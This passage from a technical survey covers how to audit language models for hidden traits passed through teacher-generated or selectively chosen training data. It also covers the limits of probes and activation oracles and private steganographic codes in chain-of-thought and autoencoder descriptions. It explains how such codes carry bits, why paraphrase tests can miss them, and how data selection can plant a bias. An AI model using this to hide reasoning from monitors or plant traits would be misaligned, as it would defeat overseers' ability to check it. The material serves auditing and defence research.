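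Hadley and Gultepe averaged these gradients over each dataset and compared the result with steering vectors for different animals. In Gemma, gradients from steered teachers' data clearly aligned with the matching animal's vector. The pattern was weaker in Llama, and data from prompted teachers showed no useful signal in either model. They found nothing when they compared activations instead of gradients.

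Blank and colleagues found a small component in the right direction for a teacher model prompted to love cats, after subtracting the gradients of ordinary numbers. But they used a vector computed from the teacher's system prompt, and an auditor who already had that prompt would have little need for the audit.

Testing more suspected traits also makes a false match more likely. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but the best of 10,000 random candidates would reach about 0.085. An auditor should therefore run the same search on data from an unbiased teacher and compare the highest scores. Hadley and Gultepe admit that they would probably not have identified the traits without the correct vectors.

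### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues removed the need for a list of suspects. If a teacher with system prompt s* wrote the data, the expected loss of its base model under another prompt s is

L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

H is the entropy of the teacher's answers, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the answers under s differ from those under s*. D is never negative and is zero for the true prompt, so no other prompt can fit the data better on average. In principle, an auditor can find the true prompt by searching for the one with the lowest loss.

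Trying every possible text is impossible, so their method, SALVE, first uses gradients to learn a set of vectors that act as a prompt. It then asks the model to put those vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On numbers from Qwen2.5-7B teachers, 18 of the 20 prompts SALVE recovered named the right animal. They compared SALVE with OPRO, an earlier method in which a language model (here GPT-5.4-mini) proposes new prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores of previous prompts. None of OPRO's 20 prompts named the animal.

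SALVE often identified the animal even when a student trained on the same numbers did not acquire the preference. A student that shows no change therefore doesn't prove that the data is free of the trait, because a different training method might bring it out. SALVE was much less reliable with steered teachers, whose bias may be hard to put into words. It can also produce made-up content. One prompt correctly revealed a tendency to flatter users but also included a complaint about carbohydrates.

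### Records of who wrote the data

Transfer is most reliable within one family of models, so it helps to record which model wrote each item. The brand name is not enough, as the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows, so the record has to include the base model and the system prompt. Using a teacher from another family lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because later work cited by Hu and colleagues found transfer between families when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

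An auditor who checks only who wrote the data will also miss bias introduced by selection. Hu and colleagues used a language model to choose 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse answer. The selection favoured pairs that agreed with a hidden prompt calling for flattery or harm. Training on the chosen pairs shifted five different models towards the trait, although no biased model had written the answers. Choosing that many pairs can convey up to about 158,000 bits without altering the text, so an auditor needs to know the selection rule as well as the author.

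### Comparing models before and after training

The simplest comparison is to ask both versions the same questions, but this can detect only traits the auditor thinks to ask about. The test must also use the system prompts the student will have in practice, since the wolf preference nearly vanished under a different system prompt. Scoring rules can also hide a change. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves often answered "wolverine", which a search for "wolf" misses.

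Auditors can find a trait by comparing activations, even if they don't know which question would reveal it. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Minder and colleagues found traces of subliminal training in the difference between a model's activations before and after that training. In Hadley and Gultepe's own tests, the tokens most closely related to that difference plainly named the animal ("Cats", "CAT") when the teacher was steered, but were mostly meaningless when it was prompted. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead compares a student's LoRA correction with directions for particular words. It computes those directions from the base model, so it does not need the training data.

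Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait by comparing several students of one teacher. The students start from the same base model, and each trains on the teacher's data for a different task. They expect the trait to change the weights by a similar amount in every student, while the changes from learning each task vary. Their method, STIFLE, therefore averages the students' weight changes and divides the average in each direction by the variance in that direction.

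Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 8, 2 and 8 along a skill's direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, and the variances are about 0.0067 and 8. Dividing each average by its variance gives a score of 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill. Egan and colleagues report that this method recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B without any labels, and that removing the direction suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks.

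STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait to pass on, so the auditor has to amplify the direction in the model and see what changes. A harmless formatting habit that appears in every dataset could score as highly as a dangerous preference, and STIFLE could miss a trait that affects the datasets unevenly. Egan and colleagues consider an uneven trait less of a threat because students would not inherit it reliably, but a developer might use the one dataset that transmits it strongly.

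## Testing what internal representations contain

Searching for subliminal signals often requires examining a model's activations, because the training data looks harmless. The usual tool is a probe, which researchers also use to test whether an intermediate representation contains something its designers meant to keep out, such as a speaker's identity in a code meant only for words. Probe scores are easy to misread, because a high score can reflect what the probe itself learned rather than what the representation contains, and a low score can mean that the probe was too weak.

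### How a probe works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word by a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. They wanted to know whether these vectors indicate a word's part of speech. A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Run the model on sentences in which people have labelled every word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Record the vector h for each word from one layer.
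2. Train a predictor on the vectors and leave the model itself unchanged. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities and training adjusts only A and b.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.
4. Compare the result with a baseline, such as always giving a word its most common tag.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted part-of-speech tags from ELMo's representations with 97.2% accuracy. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that could only identify each word would also do well by memorising its tag. The high accuracy alone is therefore not strong evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

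### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. The tags in this control task don't depend on grammar, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

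| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 points on the real tags, yet it memorised random ones almost as well. Its accuracy of 97.3% is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo organises words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

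A control task rules out only the shortcut it was built to detect. For example, a probe for politeness might respond to sentence length, and a control task that assigns random tags to single words would not expose that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

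Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model for the tag. It scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested otherwise. The study questions the assumption that a control score measures only the probe. Representations that make words easier to identify would also make random tags easier to memorise.

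### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender who knows the vectors and the tags, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the tags. One version works as follows:

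1. The sender transmits the tags for the first 0.1% of the words without any prediction, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and one of 0.5 costs 1 bit.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until all the tags have been sent.

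When the probe learns a regularity from few examples, it saves bits early, so the total code is short. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the random tags needed about five times as many bits (515 kilobits, compared with 96 for the real tags).

The probe did better on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%) when it used the vectors ELMo assigns to words before taking context into account, so selectivity was negative. This happened because each word has exactly one random tag, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The real tags still had a shorter description (173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random tags), so the vectors did contain a regularity related to grammar.

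A second version also counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. Voita and Titov report that description lengths, unlike accuracies, were stable across ten probe settings. The measure still depends on the learning algorithm the sender and receiver agree on, so it describes the representation and that algorithm together.

### Information that a limited reader can use

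In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to asking how much information about grammar a model's representations contain. The language model BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality the vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them.

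They also reject the preference for weak probes. Let T be the tag, R the vector and H_q(T|R) the probe's average cost in bits per tag. Then

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train. Memorising words doesn't count against the probe, since memorisation is part of knowing a language.

As a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's use of context contributed only 0.16 bits. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT's largest gain over fastText in eleven languages was 12% of the total uncertainty. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was zero or slightly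 negative in six languages. BERT's vector also identifies the word, so the true gain can't be negative. Even these strong probes therefore failed to extract all the information in the vectors.

The theorem is a problem for auditors because a typical hidden layer is wide enough to preserve its whole input. In this sense, the layer contains every property of the input, including those it was supposed to discard. A more useful measure has to account for what a particular reader can extract from the layer.

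Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible value y of the target. The remaining uncertainty for that reader is

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

and the usable information, or V-information, is

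I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader receives no x. The set V must include predictors that ignore x, which ensures that the result is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

Suppose a representation consists of two random bits, a and b, and the property is whether they differ. The bits determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither bit alone helps, and no linear probe can do better than assigning 50% to each answer. The usable information is therefore zero for linear probes, although a small network with a hidden layer can extract the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about properties encoded in a highly nonlinear form.

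Processing can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information, by the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message determines the plain text, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it until it is decrypted.

CycleGAN's maps fit this definition. A person looking at a map can extract almost no information about the dots on the roof, but the generator that redraws the photograph can extract a great deal. An auditor should therefore choose V to match the part of the system that takes the representation as input, because a linear probe may miss information that a deep decoder can use.

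### A speech code that also carries the voice

Voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound as if someone else had spoken the same words. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *AUTOVC*, built a system from three networks:

- A content encoder turns speech into a code that should hold what was said, but not who said it.
- A speaker encoder, trained beforehand, turns a sample of someone's voice into a vector of 256 numbers.
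- A decoder rebuilds speech from the code and the vector.

During training, the code and the vector come from the same person, and the system learns to reproduce the original recording. To convert a voice, the user supplies another person's vector.

The training loss does not penalise a content code that also carries the voice, so the design relies on a narrow bottleneck to keep the voice out. If the code has too little room for everything, the encoder should drop the voice first, because the decoder already receives it from the speaker encoder. Qian and colleagues tested this with three bottleneck widths and trained a classifier to identify the speaker from the code. The widths in the table are calculated from their settings. The encoder receives the speech as 5,000 values per second.

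| Content code | Values per second | Reconstruction error | Speaker identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5 |
| Normal | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0 |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5 |

With 40 speakers, guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The wide code leaks the most and also has the lowest reconstruction error, so a developer who looked only at that error would choose it. By Fano's inequality, a code that allows 70.5% accuracy on 40 equally common speakers must carry at least 2.9 of the 5.3 bits needed to identify one. The normal code leaks much less, but the classifier still does almost five times as well as guessing.

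Qian and colleagues measured these accuracies on the training recordings, where a classifier may succeed partly by memorising. The bound of 2.9 bits therefore holds only if the accuracy carries over to new recordings. A control with random speaker labels would show how much memorising contributes. The wide model also lacked a second loss term, which keeps the code of the rebuilt speech close to that of the original, so width may not explain the whole difference.

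The paper also proves that, for long enough recordings and a suitable width, some encoder removes the voice and keeps the rest. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds this encoder, so the probe is still necessary.

### When an adversary finds nothing

Another way to keep a property out of a representation is to train the encoder against an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the property from the representation. The encoder's weights change so that the adversary becomes less accurate. Once the adversary does no better than guessing, the property appears to be gone.

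Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether adversarial training really removes a demographic attribute from a model's internal representation. Their encoder turned a tweet into a vector, and a classifier used the vector to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. The attribute to remove was race, for which they used a proxy: whether the tweet was written in African-American English or Standard American English. Each group made up half the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

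After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker used the same architecture and data as the adversary but reached 56.0%. The test set contained 10,000 tweets, so the standard error is about 0.5 points and chance can't explain the difference. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

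| Main task | Property | Attacker, no adversary (%) | Attacker, after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweet | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but in every case the adversary's own score of about 50% was misleading. This is likely because the two networks train together. Whenever the adversary finds a pattern, the encoder can change it slightly, and the adversary has to start again. A new attacker trained after the encoder is fixed doesn't have this problem and can train for as long as necessary.

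Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, but none worked better for race in the first task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%. To locate the remaining leak, they combined parts of a leaky encoder with parts of the five-adversary one. The attacker reached 59.3% with the leaky word vectors and the five-adversary recurrent network (the part that reads the words in order), and 67.8% with the opposite combination, so most of the leak came from the recurrent network.

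Xu and colleagues found a related failure on three datasets common in fairness research. Features trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of network often revealed it to another. In terms of V-information, the training reduced the information usable by one class of predictors, V, but left it available to other classes.

The same applies to voices. Qian and colleagues cite an earlier voice converter that used adversarial training. From its code, a classifier could still tell which of 20 speakers was talking in 45.1% of recordings, compared with 14.2% for AutoVC with its normal bottleneck. A bottleneck limits how much information any classifier can extract, while adversarial training removes only what the adversary has learned to detect.

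### Whether the model uses what it contains

A probe may find information that has no effect on the output. To test for an effect, researchers can erase the information and check whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors, passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words, and measured how the predictions changed. It found that a high probing score does not mean the model uses the property for its predictions.

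Erasure has to be thorough without damaging everything else. LEACE, a linear erasure method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the average vector the same for every value of the erased property, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. After it removes part of speech, for example, nouns and verbs have the same average vector. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by squared distance.

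The guarantee covers only linear predictors. In the example with two bits, the average of (a, b) is (0.5, 0.5) both when the bits agree and when they differ. LEACE would therefore leave the representation unchanged, although a nonlinear layer can determine perfectly whether the bits agree.

If the output stays the same after erasure, the model may not use the property, or it may use a nonlinear trace of the property or recompute the property from another part of the network. If the output changes, the erasure may have removed something correlated with the property. For example, erasing grammatical gender might also remove part of a word's meaning. One safeguard is to erase the same number of random directions, which gives an estimate of general damage. If erasing a property lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 40%, and erasing random directions lowers it only to 58%, general damage explains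 about 2 of the 20 percentage points lost.

Patching replaces information instead of deleting it. The auditor runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output becomes more like the first. Voice conversion with AutoVC is a kind of patch, because it replaces the speaker vector and keeps the content code. If the converted speech still resembles the original speaker, the decoder is using voice information from the code. In listening tests, competing systems produced speech that sounded less like the target speaker when the source and target speakers were of different sexes. AutoVC showed no such decline, which suggests that the source-voice information left in its code had little effect on the output.

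Probes can help explain why some patches succeed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state would recover the correct answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The study therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't account for their scores.

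### Describing activations in words

To train a probe, an auditor must choose a property and have labelled examples of it. Several newer tools describe activations in words, so an auditor can ask open questions about them.

The logit lens, from 2020, applies a model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), it shows only the next token the model will write. The same study describes the activation difference lens, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. This removes much of what comes from the text both models read and leaves the effect of the fine-tuning, as in the tests for subliminal traits.

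*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is the speaker lying?" The procedure inserts the recorded activations at the placeholders. The oracle trains on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the tokens before or after an activation and answering questions about a system prompt.

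*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for the part of a model's internal activity that the model is ready to put into words. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures each activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). For example, an activation that tends to make the word "spider" more likely would count as representing spiders even if the word doesn't come next. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it with the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which only a small share of brain activity becomes available for report and reasoning. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache,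 two neuroscientists who work on the theory, locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

Auditors can use the lens without settling the comparison with consciousness. Because it measures effects on output, it comes closer than a probe to showing which information the model uses. But it averages those effects over many contexts, so it doesn't establish that an activation affected a particular answer. If an activation makes a word more likely in half the contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the effects may cancel out. Gurnee and colleagues' account also implies that most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space. If a teacher model that favors owls also slightly favors certain digits, that second preference might never take a form the model could put into words. Finding no sign of a subliminal signal with this lens is therefore weak evidence against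 one.

### Testing the descriptions

The best test of a tool for reading internal representations is to plant a fact in a model and see whether the tool finds it. *Activation Oracles* includes three such tests, in which the oracle has to identify a secret word that researchers trained a model to hide, biographical facts added by fine-tuning, or changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. These tests are demanding because they are a different kind of task from those the oracle was trained on.

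*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests tools on concepts that a model needs to reach an answer. For example, to complete "The capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands is", a model has to identify Peru before it can write "Lima", so the researchers know which concept should appear in the middle of the computation. They compare their own tools with Oracle Lens, another tool from Gurnee and colleagues, on the same activations from Qwen3.6-27B. This rules out layer choice as the reason the descriptions differ.

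Oracles can also miss particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can express, and examines fine-tuned oracles with such failures. If an oracle reports that a concept is absent, a linear probe for that concept is a second check that takes little compute.

False descriptions are harder to notice because an oracle is a language model and can write a plausible answer for any input. Suppose an oracle reports a hidden goal in 80% of models that have one and in 40% of models that don't. If one audited model in ten has a hidden goal, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36) ≈ 18% of the oracle's reports of hidden goals are correct. An auditor can measure the 80% rate with planted facts, but also needs models without hidden goals to measure the 40% rate.

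Asking the oracle how sure it is may not show whether its answer is correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites evidence that a linear probe on a language model's activations can predict whether the model's answer is correct, while the model's stated confidence gives almost no indication. The paper found the same problem in steered oracles.

An oracle may also answer correctly while using little information from the model under audit. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem. If an activation reveals the text that the model was reading, the oracle could infer the rest from its own general knowledge. An auditor can test for this by giving an ordinary language model the same text and question without any activations. If that model answers equally well, the oracle's answers are not evidence that the activations contain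 anything beyond the text. The auditor can also substitute activations from an unrelated text to measure how often the oracle still gives the same answer.

Oracle Lens allows a further check because its full pipeline can turn a description back into a direction in the activations. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor. A good reconstruction is less conclusive, since the wording might encode information that the second step can use but a person can't read, as CycleGAN's maps did.

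## Hidden content in the text that models write

A written description of activations can carry information beyond what its words mean. So can any other text that a model writes for use by another model or by a later step of the same model. There are usually several ways to express a thought, and the choice among them can carry information that a human reader would not look for.

### How much a text can carry

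Suppose a text has 30 places where any of four wordings would do, such as "big", "large", "sizeable" and "substantial". If each wording stands for a different pair of bits, the text can carry

30 · log₂ 4 = 60 bits

without a visible change of meaning. That is enough to single out one item from about 10¹⁸. The reader has to know the code, but nobody has to design it. Two models can develop one during training if the writer's reward depends on the reader's success.

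The text carries 60 bits only if it uses all four wordings equally often, which might look odd. If ordinary writers choose one wording 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, a code that matches those frequencies carries only about 0.85 bits per place, or about 25 bits in total.

The order and choice of facts can also carry information. Ten statements that make sense in any order can carry log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits. Choosing which five of 20 true facts to mention can carry another log₂ 15,504 ≈ 13.9 bits.

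### The paraphrase test

If the wording carries a code, rewriting the text should destroy it. The test has five steps:

1. Measure how well the reader performs its task with the writer's original texts.
2. Have a separate model rewrite each text with different words but the same statements, and check a sample for lost or altered facts.
3. Measure the reader's performance with the rewritten texts.
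4. Repeat both measurements with an independent reader that has never trained with this writer or on its texts, and so cannot know the code.
5. Subtract the independent reader's fall in performance from the original reader's fall.

The last step is necessary because every paraphraser makes mistakes, and losing facts lowers any reader's accuracy. Suppose paraphrasing lowers the original reader's accuracy from 80% to 66% and the independent reader's from 70% to 64%. Paraphrasing errors then explain about 6 points of the original reader's 14-point drop, and the other 8 may come from the removal of a code.

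The subtraction assumes that losing facts lowers both readers' performance equally. An auditor can check this by deleting known facts from the original texts and comparing how much each reader's performance drops. The original reader may also be used to the writer's style, in which case unfamiliar wording would lower its performance even if the text contained no hidden code.

### Written reasoning

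Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer a question. The steps may help because of what they mean, because their phrasing carries a code, or only because the model performs more computation before it answers.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether written reasoning improves a model's answers because its phrasing carries hidden information or because the extra tokens allow more computation. The researchers paraphrased the reasoning to test the first explanation and replaced it with filler tokens (ellipses) to test the second. The results were evidence against both explanations. But they apply to the models of 2023, and developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow the reasoning.

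*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a more recent version of the filler test, which replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." because earlier research found that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model's answer changes. However, a single ellipsis removes most of the extra computation along with the content, so a changed answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Separating them requires filler as long as the original reasoning.

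A newer form of the paraphrase test uses distillation. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Roger proposed it in 2025, and Anthropic used it to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version, then tests both on new problems. If they perform equally well, auditors usually conclude that the model's success did not depend on a code.

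That conclusion holds only if paraphrasing removed the code. If the code survived, both copies could learn it and still perform equally well. The same study argues that paraphrasing by a language model cannot reliably remove every type of hidden signal. A difference in performance between the copies is also ambiguous, because paraphrasing may have introduced mistakes into the reasoning. The auditor could estimate that effect by paraphrasing human-written solutions, which can't contain the model's code.

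*NEST* (2026) and *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) report other tests suggesting that reasoning in a hidden form is much harder for models than reasoning in plain text.

### Turning activations into text and back

A private code is a more direct concern in natural language autoencoders (NLAs), because their training rewards one model for writing text that another can decode. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, where researchers have used it to audit Claude models before release.

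An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor (AR) receives only z and estimates the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

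Training begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and summarizes the information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor continues to learn from those descriptions. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

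### Why this training can reward a private code

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Suppose the verbalizer happens to write "large" slightly more often than "big" when one number in the activation is high. The reconstructor can use that difference to reduce its error, which then rewards the verbalizer for making the difference more consistent. CycleGAN's cycle loss rewarded faint patterns in maps for the same reason.

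In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start and penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current word choices and those it would have made right after the warm start.

The penalty limits a code but does not prevent it. If the warm-started verbalizer would use four wordings equally often, always choosing the one a code requires adds 2 bits of divergence per place, which is as much as the code can carry there. Always including a true detail that the warm-started verbalizer would have mentioned one time in four also adds 2 bits. The penalty therefore keeps the text close to its original style, but it does not favour true details over coded wording.

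An activation can also be reconstructed well from a poor description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, in which the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Picking one of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, which a description could carry through five free choices, each with four possible wordings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

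### Rewriting the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by changing the descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French caused only small drops. These drops did not grow during training, which is evidence against a code, because a code that training rewards should become more important over time. Removing contradictions lowered the FVE substantially, as did shortening the description to two or three sentences. Both changes also remove information, so the larger drops don't point to a code.

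*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports exact scores for a public NLA built on Qwen-2.5-7B. The scores measure how closely the direction of the reconstructed activation matches that of the original, where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
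| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that most of the score comes from the general meaning of the description. The low score for shuffled words is consistent with this, since shuffling also destroys much of the meaning. However, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score by 0.14. Part of this drop could come from a code in the choice of words, from inexact synonyms, or from a reconstructor adapted to the verbalizer's vocabulary. Testing the same changes on an independent reconstructor would help separate these causes.

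Another check is to change the meaning of the description. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation between the lines mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, although the intervention worked only about half the time. The reconstructor therefore uses at least some words in their ordinary sense, but the description could still contain a code elsewhere.

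### Replacing the reader

Dingeto also built small artificial cases in which the contents of every activation were known. In one, Dingeto trained a model on stories that filled a fixed template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. An NLA then described an activation from the middle of each story, before the activity and the ending had appeared.

In one example, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description of the activation placed her at a market with a mirror and said she went on to paint, yet its reconstruction score was 0.94. Dingeto then changed one word at a time. Replacing "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, and replacing "paint" with another activity lowered it by 0.14. The activation could not have contained the activity, so "paint" carried information about something else. With eight possible activities, the choice of activity could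 carry up to 3 bits.

A false statement can help a reconstructor without a hidden code, because a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still reveals the dynasty. To rule this out, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. In the slots with suspected codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the new reconstructor's output, so it was not simply worse at using descriptions.

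Private codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three with stories and two with a marketplace scenario. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased templates, gave nearly the same results. This is strong evidence that NLA training can produce private codes, but the tests used tiny target models and a closed vocabulary. Dingeto did not report the reader swap for the public Qwen NLA, so the artificial cases don't establish that the Qwen NLA's descriptions contain such codes.

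Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself to keep chosen facts easy for a linear probe to read. No codes appeared in the five artificial runs with this change. The result was weaker in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, but the reconstruction still depended on many false words.

### Codes that survive paraphrase

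A careful paraphraser would not have removed the code in Mia's story. It would keep the false statement that she was at a market, because changing the place would change the meaning. Careful paraphrasing would also preserve a code in a verbalizer's choice of which true facts to include. Shuffling the bullet points disrupts a code in their order, but not one in the order of facts within a bullet point.

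Failing to decode a message is as inconclusive as failing to extract training data. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) notes that a fixed set of procedures can miss information that is present. Replacing the reader with an independent one helps because the auditor doesn't need to guess the form of the code. This test can still miss a convention that both readers share, for example because they come from the same base model.

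The opposite error is also possible, because text can lose value under paraphrase without containing a code. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave one type of NLA the activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, versus 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 source tokens and no description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Much of the information needed for reconstruction can therefore come from quotation. Paraphrasing a quotation would lower the score even though nothing is hidden, so an auditor should measure the effect of removing quotations separately.

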